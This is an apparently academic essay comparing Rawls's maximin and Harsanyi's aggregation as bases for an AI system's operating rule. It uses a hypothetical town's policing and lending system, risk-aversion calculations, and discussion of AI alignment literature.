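Adding 20 drivers to a list was enough to change the observer's choice for the town. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls starts from the conviction that some protections should not depend on how many people would gain from removing them. He writes that each person has an inviolability that even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override, so a greater good for many does not make up for a loss of freedom for a few. His argument from behind the veil tries to show that people who cared only about their own prospects would insist on such protections too.

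### Liberties that come first

Rawls's parties choose from a list of conceptions of justice that philosophers have proposed, including several versions of utilitarianism. They compare the conceptions in pairs until one is left. Rawls argues that they would choose his own conception, which consists of two principles.

One principle gives everyone an equal right to a full set of basic liberties. These are freedom of conscience, thought, speech and association, the right to vote and hold office, bodily integrity, personal property, and the protections of the rule of law, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if they come with positions that everyone has a fair chance of reaching, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. The second condition is called the difference principle.

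Because the liberties have priority, a society may limit a basic liberty only to strengthen the whole system of liberties, never to make people richer, even the poorest. In his later work, Rawls put meeting people's basic needs ahead of the liberties, to the extent necessary for people to understand and use their rights. He also allowed a looser rule for societies whose circumstances are too bad to sustain the priority of liberty.

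In the town, the priority of liberty would forbid a policing system that searched the homes of the 10 without cause, even if the searches raised house prices. If the searches prevented assaults, the case would be harder, because bodily integrity is a basic liberty too. Rawls gives no formula for resolving conflicts between basic liberties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected reasonable people to disagree about these conflicts and left the decisions to legislatures and courts.

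The same difficulty comes up when people write the liberties into rules for AI. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, turns Rawls's list into guidelines, the first of which is that developers and deployers should ensure a system does not threaten anyone's basic liberties. She concludes that AI should not enable mass surveillance, even where it would benefit the worst-off. But she is undecided about autonomous weapons, which threaten people's bodily integrity but might also reduce casualties.

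### When maximin is reasonable

Rawls did not recommend maximin as a general policy. To follow it is to choose as if an enemy were going to assign your place in society, and he thought this sensible only under three conditions:

- The chooser has no basis, or a very shaky one, for estimating how likely each outcome is.
- The maximin option guarantees her a result she can live with, and she cares relatively little about what she might gain above it.
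- All the other options have possible outcomes that she could not accept.

Rawls argued that the choice of principles for a society meets all the conditions for using maximin. It determines the background to every later choice in a person's life, and nobody can repeat or renegotiate it. His two principles guarantee everyone enough to live by their own convictions, while maximizing average utility guarantees no minimum to anyone.

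Freedom of conscience is Rawls's clearest example. He thought that anyone who would risk her right to practise her religion for a chance of extra income did not take her beliefs seriously. Behind the veil, a person doesn't know whether she has religious beliefs, but she knows that people usually do. Even if she turns out to have none, she will not want to live in a society that punishes unbelievers.

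Critics often say that this makes the parties timid. Rawls answered that the parties don't know their own attitudes to risk. A person who buys house insurance isn't necessarily timid, and even a keen gambler has a reason to play safe here, because she might never get the chance to gamble if she were born into a repressive society.

In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls said that the lack of probabilities plays a minor role and that the other two conditions are crucial. His argument therefore depends less on the dispute over 1/*n*. A party could accept that she has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to the town's minority and still refuse aggregation, because a score of 10 would be unbearable and 55 would be enough.

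### Where the maximin argument stops

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the difference principle, a rule for distributing goods, and maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty, "two very different things". Readers often assume that he derived the first from the second, because the difference principle looks like maximin applied to income. He needed to separate them because he took seriously a rival principle, restricted utility, which maximises average utility after guaranteeing basic liberties, fair opportunities and a social minimum. With those guarantees in place, the worst outcome is no longer intolerable, so the case for following maximin no longer holds.

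He defended the difference principle against this rival by appealing to reciprocity. In an invented example, equal incomes would leave two groups of equal size at 20 each, because people would have little reason to train for difficult work. Lower taxes on high earners raise both groups' incomes until the poorer group has 50 and the richer 70. Further tax cuts raise the richer group to 90 but lower the poorer group to 45. Restricted utility favours 45 and 90, which has the higher average, provided that 45 is above the social minimum, whereas the difference principle favours 50 and 70. Rawls argued that both groups gain in moving from equality to 50 and 70, while beyond that point the rich gain only at the expense of the poor.

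Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that nothing obliges anyone to take the options in that order. One could first compare equality with 45 and 90, a move that would also benefit both groups. Moving from there to 50 and 70 would then help the poor at the expense of the rich. Otsuka thinks a more personal kind of reciprocity, which compares how particular people fare with how they could have fared, does justify the difference principle.

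The maximin argument gives the parties a reason to protect liberties and a decent minimum. Anyone designing an operating rule for AI needs a separate argument to show that, as Gabriel tentatively suggested, a system should also do as much as it can for the worst-off. Philosophers who accept that conclusion still disagree about what the argument is.

### Living under the rule afterwards

Rawls also based arguments on whether people could keep to the principles after choosing them. The parties' agreement is final. Nobody may reopen it when the veil lifts and she finds herself badly placed, or agree to it while planning to break the rules if that happens. Each party therefore has to ask whether she could willingly support the principles from any position. Rawls called the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. He thought very few people could give up their prospects without resentment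 so that others who were already better off could have more.

In the town, a party who agrees to aggregation promises to support the system even if it leaves her at 10 while her neighbours have 80. Under fixed principles, she promises to accept 55 while others have 65, which is a much easier promise to keep.

Rawls had no reason to consider how an AI system changes this argument. Institutions staffed by people need officials and citizens to cooperate, so a rule that many of them cannot accept tends to break down. A town that hands its policing and lending to a machine needs much less cooperation from the people who lose under a rule, or from police officers who might have refused to mistreat them. A party behind the veil still has a reason to refuse aggregation, since she may be the one who bears the strain. But the town can no longer rely on unrest or disobedience to show that a rule is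 bad.

Publicity is another of Rawls's requirements. Everyone must know the principles and be able to use them in argument. He thought that utilitarian principles would do badly under this condition, because people who knew that they had lost out for the sake of a larger total would resent it. Equal liberties, when everyone knows about them, support people's sense of their own worth, which he called "perhaps the most important primary good". (Primary goods are things that a person needs whatever her aims are.)

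Utilitarians have two replies. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that utilitarianism might work best if only an enlightened few knew that it was the basis of the rules. Others say that people have long accepted sacrifices for their religion, and that education could lead them to do the same for the general welfare. Sidgwick's idea would be troublingly easy to apply to an AI system, since a developer could keep the real operating rule secret. Rawls objected that free and equal people should not be under any illusion about the terms on which they live together.

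*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) draws practical consequences from the publicity requirement. People can claim an explanation from the systems that decide on their jobs and loans. Developers should test such systems in advance and describe the results in plain terms, and a company's private goals are not enough to justify a system in a public role. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds that principles are easier to understand than a large set of individual choices. Written rules in general have that advantage, including the short rule "maximise everyone's average satisfaction". But to check that the system had followed this rule, a resident would also need to see how it had scored her and everybody else.

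### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi thought Rawls went wrong as soon as he chose maximin. He asks the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there the next day, and the plane might crash. Because death is worse than a dull job, maximin rules out Chicago, however small the risk and attractive the job. Someone who really lived by maximin, he adds, could never cross a street or get married.

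Rawls's conditions exclude this case. The traveller has a good idea how often planes crash, and she could do much better than the New York job. The example still casts doubt on his later remark that probabilities play a minor role. People accept risks of death for modest benefits, such as dinner across town, because the risks are small. So either probabilities matter more than Rawls came to think, or the guaranteed minimum has to be so good that almost nothing above it is worth a risk.

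Rawls himself gave a counterexample to maximin. One option pays either nothing or *n*, and the other pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 1,000, maximin gives up a chance of 1,000 to guarantee a thousandth. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that if you need exactly 1/*n* to save your life, it makes sense to take the guaranteed amount. But somebody who maximised expected utility would take it too, if she valued her life highly enough. Harsanyi had said that maximin gives good advice only where expected utility gives the same or nearly the same advice, and this example supports that claim. It also suggests that much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst outcome is. An average can reflect that too, and maximin is itself the limiting case of averaging as the chooser's aversion to risk grows without limit.

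Harsanyi's other examples concern how to distribute scarce resources. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other is dying of cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is worse off. He also imagines an extremely expensive treatment that would slightly help one severely disabled person, at the cost of denying higher education to some of the most brilliant members of society. Arrow raised a similar objection about medical procedures that keep people barely alive and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor.

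These cases count against the difference principle but not against the argument for the liberties. The pneumonia case also applies a principle for institutions to one doctor's decision, but the same objection doesn't apply to the expensive treatment, because closing universities to people to fund it would be a decision about institutions. Rawls accepted such implications. He argued that lowering the prospects of people who are already worse off for the sake of others treats them merely as means. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a resource she has no prior claim to is not using her, and that if it were, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would use everybody else. Harsanyi seems to have the better argument on this point.

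Harsanyi's example of two patients who need the same scarce antibiotic shows a risk of building Rawls's principles into a machine. A hospital's triage program applies the same rule to every case, so its rule for single decisions is also the hospital's policy. If the program always helped whoever was worst off, the cancer patient would get the antibiotic every time. This problem goes away if the principles apply to the health service and not to each choice the program makes. The service could then guarantee everyone equal access to care while the program gave scarce drugs to the patients they would help most.

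### How much is enough

Rawls's argument depends on a level at which life is satisfactory, which he described as having equal liberties, fair opportunities and an adequate income. Philosophers still disagree about how high this level is and whether he described it precisely enough. The town's index can show how much depends on the level. Suppose there is a lowest score a resident could accept, whichever group she belonged to.

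| Lowest acceptable score | Rules that guarantee it | Result of Rawls's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | All three | No case for maximin |
| Above 10, up to 40 | Aggregation with a floor; fixed principles | Rejects aggregation only |
| Above 40, up to 55 | Fixed principles | Chooses fixed principles |
| Above 55 | None | No case for maximin |

If residents could live with 30, the argument rejects aggregation and then has nothing more to contribute. Aggregation with a floor is acceptable from every position, and its higher average, 70.6 against 64, becomes a reason to choose it. A party who simply picks the highest minimum would still choose fixed principles, but she would be using maximin in a case where Rawls did not defend it. If residents need 60, no rule gives them a satisfactory life. (A choice in which every option can end in disaster is an extreme case of this.)

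The case for maximin also requires that Rawls's parties care little about what they could gain above the minimum. Each member of the majority gets 15 points less under fixed principles than under aggregation. If those points stand for shorter journeys and cheaper loans, a party might give them up without much regret. If they stand for cancers that would be detected in time if the system could use people's medical records more freely, she might care a great deal, and the case for maximin would be weaker.

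A single index can also give two residents the same score of 40, one because she is poor and the other because she cannot vote. Rawls treats these cases differently because he gives liberty priority, so no amount of income makes up for the missing vote. He could accept aggregation with a floor as a version of restricted utility only if the floor guaranteed the liberties separately, not just a minimum score.

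### Whether an AI operating rule meets the conditions

The parties in the town know that 10 of the 100 residents belong to the minority, a figure Rawls would hide from them, so they can assign themselves a one-in-ten chance of being in it. If a life at 10 points is intolerable, that chance is too high to justify aggregation, just as it would be too high a chance of a crash for anyone to board a plane. But if the minority were one person in a million, the risk would be more like that of a long drive, and a party who refused it would have to show that she had very little to gain by accepting.

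The town's choice also differs from that of Rawls's parties, who choose principles permanently, because a developer can rewrite an operating rule next month. Suppose the town tries aggregation for 5 years and then spends 45 under fixed principles. Over the 50 years, a minority member would average 50.5 points and a majority member 66.5. Fixed principles from the start would give a better minimum, 55, but 50.5 may be bearable, and the trial would raise the town's average slightly, to 64.9.

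That calculation assumes that the trial ends. Each of the 90 would lose 15 points when it ended, so if a majority vote decides on amendments, aggregation will probably stay. The parties would therefore have to choose the procedure for changing the rule along with the rule. Westerstrand notes that Rawls allowed people to re-enter the original position at any time and adjust the principles in light of their considered judgments. But the agreement does not let people reopen the terms because they have turned out to be losers. An operating rule could work the same way, with amendments allowed only for reasons that would persuade someone who did not know her position.

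Some harms also outlast the rule that caused them, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by the car. Gabriel takes a less obvious example from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who points out that when a credit-scoring system labels a person a risk and raises the price of her loan, she becomes more likely to default. Five bad years could therefore lower a minority member's score for much longer than five years, in which case the average of 50.5 would be too high.

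AI systems can certainly put people in positions they could not accept. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Rashida Richardson on systems that help decide who loses food subsidies or healthcare, with consequences that include deportation, denial of housing and death. But this is evidence about biased or careless systems, most of which were not trying to add up everyone's preferences. A system that did add them up, and accurately measured the harm of losing a home, might well have done better.

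The objection to aggregation is that it does not guarantee individuals protection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* uses the example of an innocent person whose punishment would prevent a riot. Punishing him may be in the collective interest, but it would be wrong for an AI system to do it. A defender of aggregation can reply that everyone would be afraid in a town known to punish innocent people, so punishing them would rarely increase total welfare once that fear is counted. But a party choosing on Rawls's terms wants a rule under which this cannot happen to her, so a rule that rarely allows it is not good enough.

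### Whether AI is part of the basic structure

Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, by which he meant its major institutions and how they work together. These institutions include the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family. Outside this structure, people may largely pursue their own aims. *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, so it is an open question whether its principles apply to an AI system.

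Gabriel argues that Rawls's principles apply to some AI systems. He regards the basic structure of society as made up of people and technology acting together, and he gives two grounds for applying the principles to a practice. The first is that society needs the practice to maintain fair background conditions over time, because many separate bargains can otherwise leave some people too poor to refuse whatever the rich offer. Algorithms that allocate credit, insurance and welfare now play a part in this. The second is that the practice has profound and pervasive effects on people's lives, as do programs that advise on bail and parole or direct the police.

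The argument is convincing for the town's system, which runs policing and lending. Gabriel is more cautious about systems such as search engines and recommendation systems. These shape what people believe and want, but he is unsure whether they help maintain fair background conditions, and he calls the case for extending the principles to them somewhat inconclusive. He thinks that systems outside the basic structure must still at least be compatible with just institutions.

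The scope of the principles also depends on an old dispute about what Rawls meant by the basic structure. Westerstrand describes one camp that limits it to institutions backed by legal force, which would leave out private companies, and another that includes any institution with profound effects on people's lives. Rawls's own statements partly contradict each other. Westerstrand takes the broader view and counts every organisation that provides or deploys AI. On the narrower view, the principles would cover the town's police software but not a private bank's lending model, even if the same company had built both.

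For systems inside the basic structure, Gabriel applies all of Rawls's theory. The system must support fair opportunity and respect the basic liberties, to which he thinks society may now need to add privacy. It must also leave the worst-off better placed than any alternative design would, a much higher standard than not harming them. He acknowledges that these demands can conflict. A lending program that ignores ethnicity treats all applicants alike, but if past discrimination has left the town's minority with lower incomes, it will still refuse them more often. Fair opportunity may require the program to correct for that by considering ethnicity, so the simple rule that seemed right for the car may not suit lending.

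Gabriel starts from Rawls's principles and examines where they apply, without giving a new argument that parties behind a veil would choose them. Someone who agreed with Harsanyi could accept that AI is now part of the basic structure and still conclude that the whole structure, including AI, should maximise average utility.

### Principles in place of preferences

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* reaches fixed principles by a different route, starting from the problems of using preferences as a target for AI. If a system infers people's preferences from their behaviour, many different sets of preferences will fit the same behaviour, and the system will learn least about emergencies, which people rarely face. It could instead follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed, but such people may still want to hurt someone. It could serve people's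 objective interests, such as health and security, but then it needs principles for deciding between one person's interests and another's.

The article looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all accept, each for their own reasons, rather than for the true moral theory. It does so because reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument are unlikely to bring them all to one view. A developer who built a single moral doctrine into a powerful system would be imposing it on everyone else.

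The article also raises a technical objection to adding up people's views. Social choice theorists, beginning with Arrow, have proved that any method of deriving a consistent group ranking from individual rankings must violate at least one condition that looks mild. This is a serious problem for systems that work like elections. It does not affect Harsanyi's sum if one accepts that the strength of preferences can be compared between people, because the sum uses that strength as well as the order of preferences.

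Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply the argument to two common answers to the question of what AI should do: that it should carry out its user's intentions, and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find both incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither offers reasons to the people the system affects. If the town's bank refuses someone a loan, telling her that the program did what the bank intended does not justify the refusal to her. Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI should follow principles that come out of fair processes.

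This is a case for principles over raw preferences, but it does not settle the choice between fixed principles and aggregation, because a fair process might end in Harsanyi's principle of aggregation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more directly for fixed principles, on the grounds that people will find it far easier to agree on norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. That seems right for a norm such as "do not take ethnicity into account when choosing whom to hit", although the lending example suggests that people may not agree on the details. If agreement fails, the paper still expresses the hope that people will negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes.

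In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that where reasonable people disagree, crowdsourced judgments, training on human feedback and constitutional AI all fail to give a system's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. Part of the reason is that a method for making a model follow principles does not determine who chooses them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that a constitution for an AI system may come from experts in moral theory or from a consultation of everyone affected, and the training method works equally well with either.

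The veil of ignorance does not close this gap. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody, because only actual agreements create obligations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Rawls never meant such an agreement to create obligations. He intended the original position to help people work out what their own convictions about fairness already commit them to. If so, the town's 10 minority members can use the veil to argue for fixed principles, and the other 90 can test the argument against their own beliefs. The town would still have to adopt the principles through some actual procedure.

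## How attitudes to risk move the choice

Harsanyi's observer judges a rule by the average, and Rawls's parties judge it by the minimum. Arrow showed that one formula can produce both, depending on how strongly the person using it dislikes risk. In the town, a wide range of attitudes to risk between these two extremes leads to aggregation with a floor, a rule that neither argument reached.

### From the average to the minimum

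Someone who maximises average utility can be as cautious as she likes. Rawls thought she must be neutral towards risk but, as Arrow pointed out, her utilities already reflect her caution. Suppose a resident is indifferent between a certain score of 50 on the town's index and an even chance of 40 or 80. Then 50 lies halfway between 40 and 80 in utility, so the 10 points from 40 to 50 are worth as much to her as the 30 points from 50 to 80.

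This weakens one common reason for maximin, that people choosing the rules for their whole lives should be unusually cautious. If they should be, their utilities will already reflect that caution, and a party who averaged those utilities and also gave extra weight to the worst case would be counting it twice.

Arrow then works out where growing caution leads. Let *U<sub>i</sub>* be person *i*'s place on any positive scale that ranks outcomes correctly when there is no risk. For any positive number *a*, the scale −*U*<sup>−*a*</sup> ranks them in the same order, since it rises whenever *U* does. The two scales differ only over gambles, and a larger *a* means more caution. Someone who uses the second scale, and has an equal chance of being each of *n* people, ranks arrangements in the same order as

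$$W = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i^{-a}\right)^{-1/a}.$$

To see what happens as *a* grows, write *m* for the lowest *U<sub>i</sub>* and take it outside the sum:

$$W = m\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{m}{U_i}\right)^{a}\right)^{-1/a}.$$

The ratio *m*/*U<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for whoever has least and smaller for anyone who has more, so the sum lies between 1 and *n*, and *W* lies between *m* × *n*<sup>−1/*a*</sup> and *m*. For a town of 100 people, *n*<sup>−1/*a*</sup> is 0.1 when *a* is 2, 0.63 when *a* is 10 and 0.95 when *a* is 100. As *a* grows without limit, *n*<sup>−1/*a*</sup> tends to 1 and *W* tends to *m*, the score of the worst-off person, so averaging approaches maximin.

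Rawls's case for maximin doesn't rest on extreme caution. The limit shows how cautious someone would have to be to reach his conclusion by Harsanyi's method.

### The town at different degrees of caution

The town's index measures goods, so a party has to convert points into utilities before she averages them. Economists often use the function

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-g}}{1-g},$$

with the logarithm of *x* in its place when *g* is 1. The number *g* measures risk aversion. At *g* = 0 every point is worth the same, and above 1 the function ranks gambles as Arrow's does, with *g* equal to *a* + 1. Its name, constant relative risk aversion, comes from the fact that someone with a given *g* would give up the same proportion of her score to avoid a gamble of given proportions, whether her score was high or low.

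The rules are easiest to compare by their certainty equivalents. A rule's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed score that a party would value as much as her chances under the rule. At *g* = 1, aggregation has an expected utility of 0.9 × ln 80 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 4.174, which is the logarithm of 65.0, so its certainty equivalent is 65.0.

| Risk aversion *g* | Aggregation | Aggregation with a floor | Fixed principles |
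|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
| 0.5 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 64.0 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 69.6 | 63.9 |
| 2 | 47.1 | 68.2 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 21.4 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 5 | 17.8 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| No limit | 10 | 40 | 55 |

Aggregation is best until *g* reaches about 0.48, aggregation with a floor from there to about 4.2, and fixed principles beyond that. The value of aggregation falls sharply as *g* rises because its one-in-ten chance of scoring 10 counts for more. The value of fixed principles barely changes because their two scores are close together.

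Few people know their own *g*, but they can ask themselves what certain score they would accept in place of an even chance of 40 or 80. Someone who would need more than about 58 should choose aggregation, and someone who would accept anything above about 48 should choose fixed principles. The second person would turn down an even chance of gaining 32 points to avoid an equal chance of losing 8. A person might well refuse that gamble if a score of 40 meant losing a basic liberty, but it would be odd to refuse if it only meant a smaller house.

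The choice also depends on which rules are available. If the town could choose only between aggregation and fixed principles, fixed principles would be best from a *g* of about 1.1, so a mildly cautious party would choose them. If a floor is also available, she prefers fixed principles only once *g* is nearly four times as high.

For any finite *g*, a party still prefers aggregation if the minority is small enough. At *g* = 5, this happens when the minority is smaller than about 1 in 11,000. For a minority of one in a million, she needs a *g* of about 7.4 before she prefers even the floor to aggregation.

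Someone who would not accept even the smallest chance of enslavement does not fit this scale, because she violates continuity, the last of the expected-utility axioms. Kurtulmus, in *Uncertainty behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues that continuity fails for some of the outcomes the parties face. The words people use to compare outcomes are vague, so nobody can say exactly where it starts to fail. He concludes that the parties face uncertainty even if they know they have an equal chance of being each person.

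Arrow points out that if every individual ranks liberty above all other goods, a rule that adds up everyone's satisfaction will also put liberty first. But the rule would maximise total liberty, so it could still take some from the 10 if the 90 gained more.

### Weighting outcomes by rank

An expected-utility maximiser must value a rise in her chance of a prize from 90 to 100 per cent as much as a rise from 40 to 50 per cent. Many people care more about the first, because it makes the prize certain. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks this can be rational. In her theory, a person's choices depend on utilities, probabilities and a risk function *r*(*p*), which is the weight the person gives to a benefit they have a probability *p* of getting.

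Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains the calculation with a choice between jobs. Your present job has a utility of 4. A start-up would give you 1 if it fails (a 20 per cent chance), 4 if it does moderately well (50 per cent), 6 if it does very well (29 per cent) and 7 if it is a triumph (1 per cent). You are sure of at least 1. You have an 80 per cent chance of getting at least 3 more than that, a 30 per cent chance of a further 2, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. If you multiply each step by its probability and add them up, you get the ordinary expected utility, 4.01, and you take the new job. If you discount each probability by squaring it, so that *r*(*p*) = *p*², the start-up is worth

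$$1 + 0.64 \times 3 + 0.09 \times 2 + 0.0001 \times 1 = 3.1,$$

and you stay where you are.

In the town there is only one step, from the minority's score to the majority's. Its probability is 0.9, which becomes 0.81 after squaring. If we again let index points stand for utilities, the three rules are worth

- aggregation: 10 + 0.81 × 70 = 66.7
- aggregation with a floor: 40 + 0.81 × 34 = 67.5
- fixed principles: 55 + 0.81 × 10 = 63.1

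Aggregation is best if the weight on the step is above 0.83, aggregation with a floor is best between 0.625 and 0.83, and fixed principles are best below 0.625. At a weight of 0.9 the party chooses as Harsanyi's observer would, and at 0 she follows maximin.

Buchak's method gives results similar to those for *g*, but the two methods treat a general improvement differently. If every score in the town rose by 100, a party with *g* = 1 would switch from the floor to aggregation, because she would no longer consider a minority member at 110 badly off. A party using Buchak's method would not switch, because she weights each position by its rank, not its score. As a principle for societies, the method gives extra weight to people who are relatively worse off while still giving some weight to everyone. Buchak calls this principle relative prioritarianism.

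### Caution on behalf of strangers

Buchak accepts that reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, so she needs a reason why everyone behind the veil should have the same one. Her reason comes from how we choose for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose either for yourself, but if you don't know his attitude to risk, you should choose ice for him unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

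Differences in taste don't work like this. If you are buying him ice cream and learn that most people prefer chocolate, you have a reason to buy chocolate. But learning that most people would risk the heat is not a strong enough reason to risk it for him if a sizeable minority would refuse. Buchak concludes that when we choose for strangers, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. She stops short of maximin because we owe a justification to anyone who ends up worse off than he might have been, even if he is doing fairly well, though we owe a stronger one to someone who is doing badly.

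Following Harsanyi, she assumes without argument that the parties agree on how good each outcome would be for each person and give themselves an equal chance of being anyone. She argues that because they are choosing for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they evaluate gambles with the most cautious reasonable risk function. She concludes that they all choose the same principle, and that this principle is the right one for the society.

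Buchak's shoulder example carries over easily to AI, which she doesn't discuss, because a developer who writes an operating rule is also taking risks on behalf of strangers. The rule it recommends depends on what the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk is. If it is *r*(*p*) = *p*², the town should choose aggregation with a floor. If it is *p*<sup>5</sup>, the weight on the step falls to 0.59 and fixed principles are slightly better, at 60.9 against 60.1. Buchak says that nobody can draw a precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes, so people who accept her whole argument could still disagree about the rule.

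### Objections to rank weighting

Weithman objects that the parties cannot know how many people will occupy each position. This is an especially serious problem for a party who uses a risk function, because they need to know the size of every group, while a party who follows maximin needs to know only how the worst-off fare under each rule. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the town should choose aggregation if the minority is smaller than about 9 per cent, aggregation with a floor up to about 21 per cent, and fixed principles above that. At 10 per cent, an error of two points in the head count can change the choice.

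In *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, Chung (2022) objects that the theory still lets large gains for the better-off make up for losses to the worse-off. This complaint goes back to Rawls, and Buchak had replied that a person may take extra risks with her own life but nobody may take them with other people's. Chung thinks this reply comes closer to accepting the objection than to answering it. The town example supports him, because if the majority's score under aggregation were 82 instead of 80, a party with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would choose aggregation and leave the 10 at a score of 10.

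The most damaging objection concerns policies whose effects are uncertain. In *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, Nebel (2020) imagines two people, Cat and Dan, and policies with two equally likely outcomes each. The table gives each person's score under each outcome, and the value of each policy to a party who might be either person under either outcome. The risk function is again *p*².

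| Policy | First case (Cat, Dan) | Second case (Cat, Dan) | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 30 |
| 2 | 52, 24 | 52, 24 | 31 |
| 3 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 |

In a society of two, the same function gives three quarters of the weight to the worse-off person. With these weights, policy 1 scores 32 and policy 2 scores 31 however things turn out, so policy 1 is better. Yet the party behind the veil prefers policy 2. She also prefers policy 4 to policy 3, although Cat and Dan would both prefer policy 3 if they shared her attitude to risk and knew who they were.

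The trouble arises because Buchak merges the risk of being one person rather than another with the risk of things turning out one way rather than another. Nebel considers applying the weights in two stages instead, but one order goes against preferences that everyone shares, and the other can choose a policy that turns out worse in every case. A defender could say that morality may sometimes override what everyone wants, but that would be awkward for Buchak, who justifies her principle by what one could say to each person. Harsanyi's sum avoids the problem because the average of everyone's expected utility equals the expected average utility. An AI operating rule will nearly always have uncertain effects, so anyone who wants to weight the town's residents by rank faces this problem.

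### When the odds are unknown

All these calculations give the parties definite probabilities. Arrow describes a long and unresolved dispute over whether every uncertainty can be given a probability. The mathematicians Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage thought it could, the economist Frank Knight thought it could not, and the statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin for cases where it cannot. Uncertainty with unknown probabilities is called ambiguity, and many people dislike it. They would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones than from an urn with an unknown mixture, even if they have no reason to think either colour more likely in the second.

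Suppose the town has no census and the minority's share could be anywhere from 5 to 30 per cent. A party who dislikes ambiguity could calculate each rule's average at every possible share and judge the rule by its lowest average, which always occurs when the share is 30 per cent.

| Minority's share | Aggregation | Aggregation with a floor | Fixed principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.5 | 72.3 | 64.5 |
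| 30% | 59.0 | 63.8 | 62.0 |

She chooses aggregation with a floor, so not knowing the odds isn't enough to lead her to maximin. She would choose fixed principles only if the minority's share might be above 37.5 per cent, and she would be following maximin itself only if she thought her chance of belonging to the minority might be 100 per cent.

Ambiguity and caution reinforce each other, however. At *g* = 1, the floor was well ahead with a known share of 10 per cent, but fixed principles come out slightly ahead with a worst share of 30 per cent, with a certainty equivalent of 61.8 against 61.5. A moderately cautious party who is moderately unsure of the odds can end up agreeing with Rawls, though neither attitude alone would lead her to do so.

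Even complete ignorance doesn't force anyone to follow maximin. Arrow mentions axioms that he and the economist Leonid Hurwicz gave for choice without probabilities. Under these axioms, a person's choice depends on some function of the best and worst outcomes. That function could be the minimum, which gives maximin and amounts to complete pessimism, but it could also be a weighted average. A party who gave 0.7 of the weight to the best score and 0.3 to the worst would value the three rules at 59, 63.8 and 62 and choose the floor.

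Gajdos and Kandil, who also treat the veil as a case of ignorance, derive a criterion that mixes the average with the minimum. Under this criterion, the town should choose aggregation if the minimum gets less than about 7 per cent of the weight, fixed principles if it gets more than about 31 per cent, and the floor in between.

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, identify what separates the two original rules. Adding utilities and maximin both always select something, treat everyone alike, choose what everybody likes best if there is such an option, and are stable under small changes in the utilities. They differ in how they deal with a situation that nobody can foresee. In the paper's example, Jeremy and John must decide whether to work in a laboratory or a café, and their utilities depend on the weather. With invented numbers, the problem might look like this:

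| Weather | Laboratory | Café |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Jeremy 10, John 0 | 4 each |
| Rain | Jeremy 0, John 10 | 4 each |

In either weather, adding their utilities selects the laboratory and maximin selects the café. Suppose instead that they must decide before they know the weather. If the forecast gives even chances of sun and rain, each expects 5 from the laboratory and 4 from the café, so both rules select the laboratory. If there is no forecast and they compare the worst each could get in each place, the laboratory gives each of them 0 and the café 4, so both rules select the café.

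Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, among methods with the four shared properties, only adding is always consistent in the first sense and only maximin is always consistent in the second. On this account, whether people should add or protect the minimum depends on whether they have reliable odds. If Jeremy and John have different beliefs about the weather, no method with the shared properties is always consistent with both their expectations.

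Ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, also has odd consequences. In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2020) uses a two-stage version of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg to challenge Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve's egalitarian theory of choice under severe uncertainty. A simple example shows how a second stage can cause trouble. An urn contains 100 balls, of which between 30 and 70 are red and the rest are black. You win 100 points for correctly guessing the colour of the next ball. Either guess has a worst-case chance of 30 per cent, so if you judge by the worst case, you would rather have a certain 40 points.

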